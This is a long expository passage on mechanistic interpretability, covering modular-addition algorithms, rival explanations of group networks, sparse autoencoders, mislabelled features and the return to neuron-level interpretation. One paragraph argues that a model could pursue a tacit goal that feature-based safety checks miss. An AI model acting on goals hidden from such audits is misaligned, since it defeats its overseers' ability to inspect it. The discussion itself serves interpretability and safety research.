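The right answer always scores highest because its cosine is 1 at every frequency, while every wrong answer's cosine is lower. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. The angle w(a+b−c) is k(a+b−c)/113 turns. Since 113 is prime and does not divide k, this is a whole number exactly when 113 divides a+b−c, which means that c is the right answer.

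With a single frequency, though, the right answer scores only slightly higher than the best wrong answers. Those are 1/113 of a turn away from a whole number of turns, so they score cos(2π/113), or about 0.998. At frequency 14, these answers are off by 8, because 14 × 8 = 112, which is one less than 113. A little noise in the calculation could make one of them score higher than the right answer.

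Other frequencies solve this problem because they give high scores to different wrong answers. At frequency 35, an answer that is wrong by 8 is almost half a turn away and scores −0.990. The network in the main experiment used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 55 + 71, they give these scores:

| Frequency | 13 (correct) | 21 (8 too high) | 29 (16 too high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
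| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Total | 5 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

If all five frequencies count equally, no wrong answer scores above 2.59. The network gives frequencies 42 and 52 about 1.5 times as much weight as the others, which changes the totals but not which answer scores highest.

### How well the explanation fits

Nanda and colleagues first looked for waves in the weights. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were noticeable in the table that turns each number into an activation, and the later parts of the network made significant use of only five. If the network uses this algorithm, its scores should be a sum of five cosine terms. Such a sum explained 95% of the variation in the 1.4 million scores, one for each possible answer to each question.

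They also intervened on the network and measured its loss, which is lower when the network assigns more probability to the right answers. Guessing at random among the 113 possible answers would give a loss of about 4.7.

| Intervention | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with simple wave formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Remove everything from the scores except the five frequencies | 0.00000007 |
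| Remove the neurons' output along the ten directions for the five sines and cosines | 5.27 |

The third row is the most striking, because the network did better without the parts that the explanation leaves out. They were apparently noise.

The explanation also helped Nanda and colleagues find out what happened during training. They went back to earlier versions of the network and measured how well each did with only the five frequencies, and how well it did on the training questions without them. For the first 1,400 passes the network was memorising, and the five frequencies contributed nothing. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes it came to depend on them more and more, but this didn't show in its accuracy on new questions, which was still poor. Then, up to about 14,000 passes, a penalty on large weights removed what was left of the memorised answers, and performance on new questions suddenly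 improved.

"Completely" is a slight exaggeration. The formulas do not fit the other 79 neurons well, and they only approximate the 433. But these errors seem to have little effect on the network's answers. Four more networks, trained from different random weights, used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each, though the frequencies differed.

### Clocks and pizzas

Networks with a slightly different design can add in another way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on addition modulo 59. Some of these networks used a different algorithm from the one described above. The paper calls the earlier algorithm the Clock and the different one the Pizza.

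On an ordinary clock face, the Clock algorithm adds 3 hours to 10 o'clock by adding the two angles, which gives 1 o'clock. The Pizza algorithm instead finds the point halfway between 10 and 3, inside the face. This midpoint and those of all other pairs that add up to 1 o'clock, such as 11 and 2 or 6 and 7, lie on the same line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, and these lines divide the face into slices. The network only needs to find the line closest to the midpoint.

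The Pizza algorithm has a weakness. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the face, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. The score for an answer c shows this:

Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))
Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor is close to zero when a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues used it to tell the algorithms apart. In one network, the score for the right answer depended strongly on the difference between a and b. For any one of this network's circles, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. The network got 33% of the sums right with only one circle left, and 91% with three. Having more circles helps because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

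Two networks can give the same answers to every question and still need different explanations. Which algorithm a network learns depends partly on its attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much each input symbol contributes. The Clock has to multiply numbers that depend on a by numbers that depend on b, and attention can do this. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which ordinary neurons compute easily. When Zhong and colleagues gradually reduced the role of attention, networks switched fairly sharply from the Clock to the Pizza, with a few apparent hybrids in between. By a strict measure, only 34% of their one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of these unexplained.

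McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one method. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. A number between 0 and 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 must be 10. A prime modulus such as 113 cannot be split into smaller factors like this, but networks do something similar. The neurons for each frequency narrow the answer to numbers close together on that frequency's circle, and several frequencies together leave only one. On the frequency-14 circle, for example, the neighbours of 13 are 5 and 21. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and results from experiments with many moduli and several network designs matched this prediction.

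Whether there is one algorithm here or two seems to depend on how much detail an explanation should include. We need to know that a network uses the Pizza algorithm to explain why it is less certain about 1 + 7 than about 6 + 7, but not to predict how many frequencies a larger network will learn. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, say that the field has no precise notion of a valid interpretation. They propose a way to test whether two networks share an interpretation without having to specify it.

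### Rival explanations of the same networks

Addition modulo 113 is a mathematical group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. The 120 ways of shuffling five cards form another. A network can learn to take two shuffles and output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Two teams studied networks of the same design on this task and reached different conclusions.

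In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that the network turns each shuffle into a matrix, a grid of numbers, and multiplies the two matrices. For modular addition these matrices are rotations, so the Clock is a special case. Two families of matrices explained 85% of the variation in one network's scores, and removing the more important family raised that network's loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55. Different networks learned different families. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks share a general method but that nobody can work out the details of one by studying another.

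Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated this set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices, except in the simplest family, where each matrix is a single number. They thought the neurons were sorting shuffles into sets called cosets. For instance, some neurons detect whether the combined shuffle leaves card 5 in first place. The 25 facts of this kind together identify any shuffle. Most of the earlier evidence also fitted this account, and they could not reproduce the rest.

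Stander and colleagues also predicted that a network would do better if its neurons took absolute values instead of turning negative numbers into zero. On their account, a neuron's inputs add up to zero when the combined shuffle belongs to the neuron's set, and to a positive or negative number when it does not. A neuron that turns negative numbers into zero therefore misses some of the shuffles that do not belong. Across 128 networks, switching to absolute values cut the average loss from about two millionths to less than a trillionth.

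Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) weakened this apparently strong support for cosets in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They repeated the interventions on a network that could not have been working as the coset account says, and the results went in the same direction. They also found a structure that both earlier teams had missed. Each neuron's weights come from a small set of points, such as five evenly spaced points on a four-dimensional sphere, and a shuffle's matrix only swaps these points with one another. Such weights have both the matrix pattern and the coset pattern, so each team had correctly described part of what the neurons do, but neither had fully explained how the neurons work together.

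To check their own account, Wu and colleagues turned it into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for a network. Trying all 14,400 pairs of shuffles gives the exact accuracy, but a correct explanation should provide a shortcut. For 100 networks, the program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them. It guaranteed nothing for about half of the networks, many of which differed from the account in ways that Wu and colleagues could identify. A similar program based on cosets guaranteed nothing for any network, but this doesn't prove the coset account wrong, because the program may have been too cautious. Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the networks, even though all the networks do the task almost perfectly.

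### Thousands of explanations for one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) searched systematically for rival explanations. They trained a network with two layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several combinations of simpler logical steps can compute this. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether the first input is 1 and the second is not, or the second is 1 and the first is not.

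The network was small enough for them to test every circuit inside it. They found 85 that compute "exclusive or" perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then asked which logical steps the neurons in each circuit could be carrying out, and found an average of about 536 consistent answers per circuit, or 45,543 in total. When they started from two candidate algorithms instead, they found 159 ways of matching them to the neurons so that every intervention had the predicted effect, with at least one such match for each algorithm.

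The problem was worse in larger networks. As the layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations that started from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one explanation.

Méloux and colleagues suggest two responses. Researchers could accept several explanations if each one helps them predict or control the network, just as physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Or they could adopt stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network and justify whatever it leaves out.

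The explanation of modular addition would probably do quite well on a stricter test. It has to account for 12,769 possible inputs, whereas an explanation of "exclusive or" has only four to get right. A circuit that works by itself may not be the one the whole network relies on, but Nanda and colleagues showed both that the five frequencies are enough and that the network fails without them. They did not check every possible rival explanation, though, and the research on shuffles shows that a good explanation can fit a great deal of evidence and still miss something important.

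### What the network and its interpreters had in common

None of these researchers communicated with the networks they studied. The networks had no words to accept or reject the label "clock", and their training data contained only correct answers, with no human language. Yet researchers can prove why the algorithm works, say which changes will ruin it, and trace its development through training. They can also predict some of its behavior without calculating, which some philosophers think understanding requires. For example, anyone who has followed the Pizza algorithm can see that it will struggle with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. If understanding a network required sharing a practice with it, none of this would count as understanding, which is hard to believe.

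Someone who thinks that shared practices matter can reply that the researchers relied on mathematics throughout, and that mathematics is a shared practice. Splitting a pattern into waves is a standard technique, and without it the weights would have looked like random numbers. Stander and colleagues could identify the cosets because mathematicians had already listed all 156 subgroups (smaller groups inside a group) for shuffles of five cards. They also had every possible input and a thoroughly studied task, and still found the work difficult. But the researchers shared this practice with each other, not with the networks. When the teams disagreed about matrices and cosets, they turned to experiments and proofs.

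People also chose the task, and their choice determines what counts as a mistake, as it did for the ferry network. Kripke's sceptical argument has less force here than usual, because researchers can check all 12,769 sums, so there is no untested sum on which the network might be doing something else.

Researchers still cannot tell from the weights what the symbols mean. Suppose each symbol stands for twice its usual number, modulo 113, so that "5" means 10 and "60" means 7. The network's correct answers are still correct, because if a + b = c then 2a + 2b = 2c. The circle of frequency 14 becomes a circle of frequency 7. Multiplying by any other number from 1 to 112 also works, so there are 112 ways to read the symbols, and every weight and every intervention is consistent with all of them. As with the shifted Othello board, the choice of reading doesn't affect anything researchers want to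 predict.

The small network is an unusually favourable case because it doesn't use words, so its usage can't conflict with the researchers' own. Language models are different, even when they do arithmetic. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes research by Feucht and colleagues showing that Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, uses a single base-ten mechanism for ordinary sums, for finding the month six months after August, and for finding the day five days after Wednesday. Base ten is a human convention, which the model presumably picked up from human writing, so a full explanation of its arithmetic would have to mention how people write numbers. Researchers can at least check that explanation against answers that everyone accepts, since six months after August is always February. For most of the features they find in language models, they have no agreed answers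 to check against.

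## How features have been found and named

The researchers who studied modular addition could check the label "cosine at frequency 14" against a formula. Most features in image and language models have labels from ordinary speech, such as "curve" or "coffee", and a label like "coffee" can't be checked against a formula. How much to trust such a label depends on where it came from and what could have shown it to be wrong.

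### Starting with a concept

At first, researchers mostly chose a concept and then looked for it. Someone training a probe to detect nouns, for example, takes the concept from grammar and the correct answers from people who labelled the words. If the probe fails, the activations probably don't carry the information in a form it can use. Success is harder to interpret, because the probe may have learned the task itself instead of finding the answer in the activations. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this by also training a probe to predict an arbitrary label for each word, so that "dog" might always be a 7. A probe that does almost as well on arbitrary labels as on nouns and verbs has probably memorised words.

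David Bau and colleagues searched for many concepts at once in 2017, using a method they called network dissection. They gathered photographs in which people had marked the pixels that show each of about 1,200 concepts, including colours, materials, objects and kinds of scene. A unit in an image classifier scans the whole photograph, so its activations form a map. For each unit, Bau and colleagues took the places where it was in the top 0.5% of its activations and compared them with the marked pixels:

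overlap = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in at least one region)

Each unit got the label of the concept with the highest overlap, if that overlap was above 0.04. This threshold is lenient, since two regions of 500 pixels each can pass with only 39 pixels in common. A unit that responds to something missing from the list gets the label of a similar concept, or no label. Bau and colleagues also replaced the units with random mixtures of them, which preserve all the information, and found far fewer concepts. This suggested that training had put some concepts in single units.

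In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues introduced a method that lets users supply their own concepts. To find out whether a classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras, a user collects photographs of striped things and some random photographs, then trains a probe to separate the two groups, which gives a "stripes" direction. The user then checks whether a small step along this direction would raise the zebra score. If it would for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the result is 0.8. Kim and colleagues repeated this with many sets of random photographs, and rejected a concept if its results were no different from those of directions fitted to random photographs alone. This test can catch a meaningless direction, but if all the striped photographs happened to show shirts, the direction might represent shirts and still pass.

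When researchers choose a concept before looking at the network, they already have a standard for judging whether a unit matches it. If a unit labelled "lamp" is active for the moon, that counts as an error by the standard of the people who marked the lamps. But researchers find only the concepts they think to look for.

### Naming what a neuron responds to

Other researchers started with a neuron, looked at what activated it, and chose a label for it. Chris Olah's group found curve detectors this way, then tested the label on artificial curves. This approach can find features nobody expected, but the label starts out as a guess about what a set of examples has in common.

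The "sentiment neuron" of 2017 came from a mixture of the two approaches. Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a network with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, without labelling which reviews were favourable. They then fitted a simple classifier to the units, using sentences that people had marked as positive or negative, and found that one unit mattered far more than the others. This unit alone sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for all 4,096. They could also make the network generate favourable or hostile reviews by fixing the unit's value.

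The concept of sentiment came from the researchers and their marked sentences, but it was surprising that so much of it was in one place. An intervention also supported the label. But in product reviews, "positive sentiment" and "recommends the product" apply to nearly the same texts, as "delay" and "refund due" do in the ferry company's records. A fond obituary would help to separate the two review labels, because it expresses warm feeling without recommending anything.

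### Neurons with unrelated jobs

Many neurons had no obvious label. One neuron in InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such neurons, which researchers call polysemantic, seemed to be common in language models. In 2023, a rater at Anthropic scored neurons in a small language model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0 because the rater couldn't form a hypothesis about it. That year, researchers at OpenAI counted only about 1.7% of a model's neurons as interpretable, even by their most generous measure.

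Superposition offered an explanation. If the ferry network had only two neurons but had to keep five topics apart, it could give each topic a direction in a plane, 72 degrees from the next. The table shows how far two messages would lie along each direction.

| Topic | Message about a delay | Message about a delay and a dog |
|---|---|---|
| Delays | 1 | 0.19 |
| Tickets | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Dogs | −0.81 | 0.19 |
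| Luggage | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| Parking | 0.31 | −0.50 |

If the next layer ignores everything below 0.35, it handles the first message correctly but treats the second as a message about tickets, which the passenger never mentioned. Superposition is therefore useful only if most features are usually absent, so that few occur together. In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic trained tiny networks on artificial features and found that five features could settle into this pentagon if each was rare enough.

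The arrangement also makes single neurons hard to interpret. If the first neuron lies along the "delays" direction, the second is at right angles to it and activates at 0.95 for tickets and 0.59 for dogs. A researcher who looked only at the second neuron would see it respond to two unrelated topics.

A neuron can also respond to unrelated things for other reasons, and the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three. In the simplest, features are at right angles to one another but don't line up with the neurons. In a network with two topics and two neurons, each neuron might respond to both topics even though there are enough neurons for each topic to have its own. Finding polysemantic neurons is therefore not enough to show that a network uses superposition.

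### What a sparse autoencoder optimises

If features overlap like this, researchers have to work out which directions a network uses before they can label any of them. They began to use sparse autoencoders on language models in 2023 for this purpose. For an activation x, a typical autoencoder computes

h = ReLU(W₁(x − b) + c)
x̂ = W₂h + b

Here h is a long list of amounts, one for each candidate feature. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The columns of W₂ are the candidate features themselves, b and c are learned adjustments, and x̂ is the rewritten activation. Training adjusts W₁, W₂, b and c to minimise

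‖x − x̂‖² + λ(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₘ)

The first part is the squared error in the rewritten activation. The second part is a penalty for every candidate feature in use, scaled by λ. Each column of W₂ has length 1 because training could otherwise avoid the penalty by using tiny amounts of very long columns.

The ferry network's activation (3, 4, 1) can serve as an example, with b and c set to zero. Suppose the list has two entries, (0.6, 0.8, 0) for "delay" and (0, 0, 1).

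| Way of rewriting (3, 4, 1) | Squared error | Sum of amounts | Cost if λ = 0.1 | Cost if λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of "delay" and 1 of (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 6 | 0.6 | 12 |
| 5 of "delay" only | 1 | 5 | 1.5 | 11 |
| 5.1 of an entry that points exactly at (3, 4, 1) | 0 | 5.1 | 0.51 | 10.2 |

Using both entries scores better than leaving one out only when the penalty is low. So the researcher's choice of penalty partly determines whether the autoencoder appears to find one feature or two in this message. The last row scores best at either penalty, so if the list has room, training favours an entry that fits this one message and gives no information about other late boats.

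Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) recount in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that Anthropic found one San Francisco feature in a list of 1 million features, two in a list of 4 million, and eleven in a list of 34 million. Anthropic thought even the longest list was orders of magnitude short of complete, but Ronge and colleagues point out that nobody has said what a complete list would be.

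The formula rewards accurate rewriting with few entries and does not measure whether the entries mean anything. Researchers hope that entries learned this way will also make sense to people, and in Anthropic's 2023 study they often did. The rater who typically gave neurons a 0 gave the autoencoder's features a median score of 12.

### Labels that a model writes

Nobody can read through 34 million entries, so researchers usually have a language model write the labels. The standard procedure, which Ronge and colleagues quote from a 2023 paper by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, has four steps:

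1. Collect passages in which the feature is active.
2. Ask a language model to describe what they have in common.
3. Give a model the description and have it predict how active the feature will be in other passages.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, which is the label's score.

A low score counts against a label, but a high score is weaker evidence than it seems because it depends on which passages the researchers used. Suppose a feature is active for any word that begins with "coff". In a sample of 1,000 passages, 100 mention coffee, 2 mention a coffin, and the rest mention neither. The label "coffee" is correct for 998 of them, and its correlation with the feature is about 0.99. If half the passages mentioned coffee and the other half mentioned coffins, the same label would be wrong half the time.

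The score also concerns only what activates the feature, not what the feature does to the output.

Automated labelling adds a language model to researchers' shared practice of naming features. The label usually comes from a different network from the one under study, which has no way to correct the label, so this isn't an exchange with the studied model. The labelling model also learned its vocabulary from human writing, so it will tend to suggest concepts that people often write about, such as coffee, over ones they rarely mention, such as words beginning with "coff".

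### Coffee and coffins

Ronge and colleagues tested labels of this kind, written by OpenAI's o4-mini, for Llama 3.1-8B. They used publicly available autoencoders with over 30,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers.

Some of the labels did well when tested. A feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active for coffee words in English, German and Japanese. Without intervention, the model's stated favourite drink was a margarita, but it changed to coffee when Ronge and colleagues strengthened this feature. More abstract labels, such as one about regret and mourning, also passed.

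Others did not match what activated the feature:

| Label, shortened | What activated the feature |
|---|---|
| References to coffee | "Coff", including in "coffin" |
| The word "Morocco" and related concepts | "Mor", including in "morsel" and "morals" |
| Exposure to hazards or influential experiences | "Exposure" in any sense, including in photography |
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | Words after "cup of" or "drank", including "poison", but not "coffee" by itself |
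| Climate change and its impacts | Over 96% of all words and word fragments |

Ronge and colleagues confirmed the first result with an intervention. They gave the model the start of a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, and it began to write about a coffin. When they suppressed the supposed coffee feature, it wrote about a casket instead.

Labels also suggested differences that Ronge and colleagues could not find. In layer 18, five features had labels about coffee, such as "references to cafés and coffee culture". For each label, Ronge and colleagues chose ten words or phrases that should fit it better than the other four labels, like "WiFi" for the café feature and "Pinot Noir" for the one about wine and coffee. The matching feature was the most active for only two of the five groups of words, after they adjusted for how active each feature could get. Three features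 in other layers shared the label "references to coffee" but were active for different words.

Ronge and colleagues picked their examples by hand, saying they lacked the resources for a representative sample, so these results do not give a failure rate. They argue that even a few failures this easy to find are worrying if people want to rely on labels for safety.

They also don't show whether the features, the labels or the interventions were at fault, which seems to vary. "Begins with 'coff'" is a clear description that anyone who can spell could use, so in that case the label was at fault, and an ordinary test exposed it. But a feature that is active almost everywhere may have no good short label.

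### Two lists for one network

A label can also be accurate for a feature that another autoencoder would never have found. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations from the same model, changing only the random starting weights, and then matched the features with the most similar directions. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders with about 131,000 features each had only 30% of their features in common.

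They found the same problem in three language models, though it was milder for autoencoders that use the formula above than for a newer design that keeps a fixed number of the largest amounts. They concluded that such a list is a useful way to divide up a model's activations, not an inventory of the features the model really uses. Two lists can therefore differ without either being wrong, though a label on either one can still be mistaken.

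Autoencoders also leave things out. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that when researchers replace a model's activations at one layer with an autoencoder's version of them, the model typically predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The researcher Neel Nanda replied that it is hard to convert lost performance into computing power accurately. But if Bushnaq is even roughly right, much of what the model has learned is missing from the list of features, so researchers can't label it.

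### Computation without a feature

Even a perfect list of features could leave out something important, because a network can follow a rule without a feature that represents it. The ferry network has a direction for delay, but no number in it represents the rule "send a form if there was a delay". The network follows this rule because of how its last step adds and subtracts.

In the 1970s, the philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the example of a chess program's designer who said that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This description was useful and accurate for predicting the rival program's play, but that aim was not written anywhere in the program. It resulted from many detailed procedures. Dennett later called this kind of representation "tacit", as opposed to explicit representation in a particular part of the system.

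Other parts of a network may be explicit but have no label in terms of inputs or outputs. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter. The counter has a definite job, but someone who collected the inputs for which it stood at 7 would find nothing in common among them. A feature might also do different jobs in different circuits. It might help the model choose between "is" and "are" in one sentence, while its strongest activations elsewhere suggest a much narrower topic. In both cases a researcher has to understand the surrounding calculation before choosing a label, whereas researchers usually find features first and circuits afterwards.

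Someone who tries to show that a model is safe by checking that none of its features is dangerous could miss a model that reliably acts as if it had a certain goal, because that goal might be tacit. This argument does not show that the labels of existing features are wrong. It also does not show that tacit computation is impossible to understand, since anyone can describe the ferry network's last step.

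### The return to neurons

Researchers had turned to autoencoders because single neurons seemed hopeless to interpret. In 2026, several groups concluded that researchers had given up on neurons too soon. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do, and used neurons to trace circuits without training a second network.

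Cammarata helped find some of the original evidence for superposition, and now argues that he and others misread it. He returned to the neuron for cats and cars and concluded that it responds to a V shape that both have, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Another famous case was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah had thought the dog neurons stored the car feature until later neurons recovered it, but Cammarata now says no later neuron reads that combination of neurons.

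He also retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with design improvements that became common after its release. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100% in the new version. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general, while the larger ones had separate neurons for many kinds of car. If superposition were responsible for confusing neurons, the smaller networks should have combined unrelated things in single neurons.

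For language models, Cammarata's evidence is more tentative. Besides the roughly 90% of cases with one main job, he estimates that about 7% have two related jobs and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He warns that these figures depend on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. For example, one neuron activates strongly for the Titanic and weakly for other voyages and for steam engines, so whether it has one job or several depends on the cutoff. Chris Potts of Stanford University, whom *Media Monitor* also cites, thinks the essay is little more than a hunch.

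Tigges and colleagues provided more systematic evidence from another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%, so a researcher can understand most of what the neurons do from their strong activations. To test how well descriptions could stand in for neurons, they removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones that another model had predicted, word by word, from the neuron's description. This repaired 73% of the damage that replacing the strong activations could repair.

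### Labels for what a neuron does

Most earlier labels described what activates a neuron. Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron contributes to the output. In a language model, every layer adds numbers to a running total, called the residual stream, which later layers use as input. A neuron always adds the same list of numbers, multiplied by its activation. This list can favour certain words in the output, and researchers can use those words to label the neuron or to check a label based on its inputs.

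One neuron in Llama 3.1-8B adds the word "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel, two subjects with almost nothing in common. An earlier automated label for this neuron, based on its inputs, did not mention John.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's contribution also meant roughly the same thing in most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they used selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword search but did less well than most classifiers trained on labelled examples.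 This is a useful outside check because people had decided which texts were harmful without looking at any neuron.

These findings don't rule out superposition everywhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream (the totals that neurons read from and add to), where there is more pressure to save space. She doesn't expect it in the MLP neurons, because she thinks superposition in both places would cause too much interference.

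A short description of each neuron also does not make a whole model easy to understand. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test of switching off weak neurons on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons that had to stay on fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number that had to stay on per word grew about twentyfold because the largest model has so many more neurons. Explaining a single prediction would therefore mean considering far more neurons, however clear each one was.

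In December, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to break models down completely into interpretable components. The team now puts more effort into work that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved.

### Human concepts or common inputs

The easily labeled neurons of 2026 might show that networks have many of the same concepts as people, or only that human labels fit the inputs researchers usually try. These explanations are hard to tell apart because a network trained on human writing learns how people use words. Distinguishing Colorado from other places helps a network predict what people will write about it, so it would be strange if training produced no neuron for Colorado.

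The tests that Tigges and colleagues used do not rule out the less impressive explanation. The 95% accuracy was for telling passages that activate a neuron from random text, which is easy. The label "coffee" would pass this test for a feature that is active for "coff", since random passages seldom mention coffins. Tigges and colleagues also used descriptions to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion words and word fragments of existing text. This shows that a description can work beyond the examples it came from. Yet a paragraph full of the word "coffee" would also strongly activate the "coff" feature. Writing text to match a label can show that matching text activates the feature, but not that the label covers everything else that does. Researchers would learn more from testing near misses, such as a funeral passage that mentions a coffin for the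 label "coffee".

The word-by-word test is stricter because it can penalise a description that misses some of a neuron's strong activations, but it still depends on the text in which those activations occur. This is a particular problem if people want to understand how models behave in new situations. The pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026), replying to the two Goodfire studies in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that researchers originally took up mechanistic interpretability partly to anticipate problems that nobody had yet observed. A label that works on ordinary text may fail in those cases.

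A neuron can also be easy to describe without matching any human concept. Cammarata followed one that at first detected the letters "iy". During training it came to detect "diy" as well, and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalization and thinks it explains most of the neurons that still seem to detect several different things. Each step makes sense to anyone who reads English, but nobody groups things this way. A researcher can understand the neuron by learning how these strings are connected, even though no single word covers them.

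Tigges and colleagues similarly note that whether a neuron has one meaning or several can depend on what someone counts as a single concept. They therefore sort a neuron's activations mainly by the computation they belong to, and only then check whether the texts have similar meanings. This makes the explanation depend less on the researcher's vocabulary. For example, the description "adds the word 'John'" is correct whether or not the network has any concept of an apostle.

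A network that treats unusual cases differently from people may still have a human concept, because people also learn words mostly from common cases and disagree about unusual ones. Two people who disagree about whether coffee liqueur counts as coffee can ask each other why it matters, and one of them may change their mind. A researcher can't have that discussion with a neuron. If the neuron is active for coffee liqueur, the researcher can find out what the network does as a result, and then has to decide whether "coffee" is still the right word.

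## Whether networks have concepts that people cannot grasp

When "coffee" is the wrong label for a feature, a researcher can look for a better one, such as "begins with 'coff'". This assumes that people have, or could learn, a concept that fits what the network does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider what happens if they can't. They write C_H for the set of concepts that people understand and C_M for the set that a machine uses. If C_M lies entirely within C_H, people can immediately understand every concept the machine uses. Otherwise, some machine concepts are ones that people do not have, and some of these may be alien concepts (C_A), which matter to the network's computation but which nobody can effectively translate into human terms. If a network relies heavily on alien concepts, interpretability research may make little progress in explaining it.

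Even concepts that people and networks seem to share may differ in detail. For example, in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) expect a network's concept of sentiment to differ from a person's in ways that another person's would not.

### Unfamiliar, hard to learn or impossible to grasp

People can lack a concept and still be able to learn it. *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward, 2009) observes that someone who has never seen snow may be unable to think about snow falling, but they could learn to in a single winter's day. The neuron that detects "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself" is unfamiliar in the same way, because people have no word for what it detects but can understand it from a short explanation.

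Other concepts are hard to learn. Four chess world champions learned new concepts from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game, but weaker players might not have been able to. Hewitt and colleagues call these concepts "alien, but learnable", so they are not alien in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense.

To illustrate what is impossible to grasp, Edward describes a child who knows the rules of chess and watches a player resign. The players show the child on the board how the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves. The child still can't follow, and tests show that this child will only ever understand simpler cases. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), the philosopher Thomas Nagel similarly argues that because people with a permanent mental age of nine cannot understand some truths that other adults can, there may be truths that only beings with much greater abilities than ours could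 understand.

Edward's child has every concept that the explanation uses but cannot put the steps together. A network with no alien concepts could be impossible to understand for the same reason, for instance if every neuron had a clear label but explaining one prediction required thousands of them.

It can be hard to tell which of these cases applies. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol. Nine years later, Hewitt and colleagues wrote that people still did not understand the general concept behind the move. People may be unable to grasp the concept, it may only be difficult, or the move may not have depended on a general concept.

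### Explanatory Optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the name Principle of Explanatory Optimism to the conjecture that people can understand networks. It has two versions:

- **Strong:** people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence whose implicit knowledge falls within a certain "explanatory complexity class".
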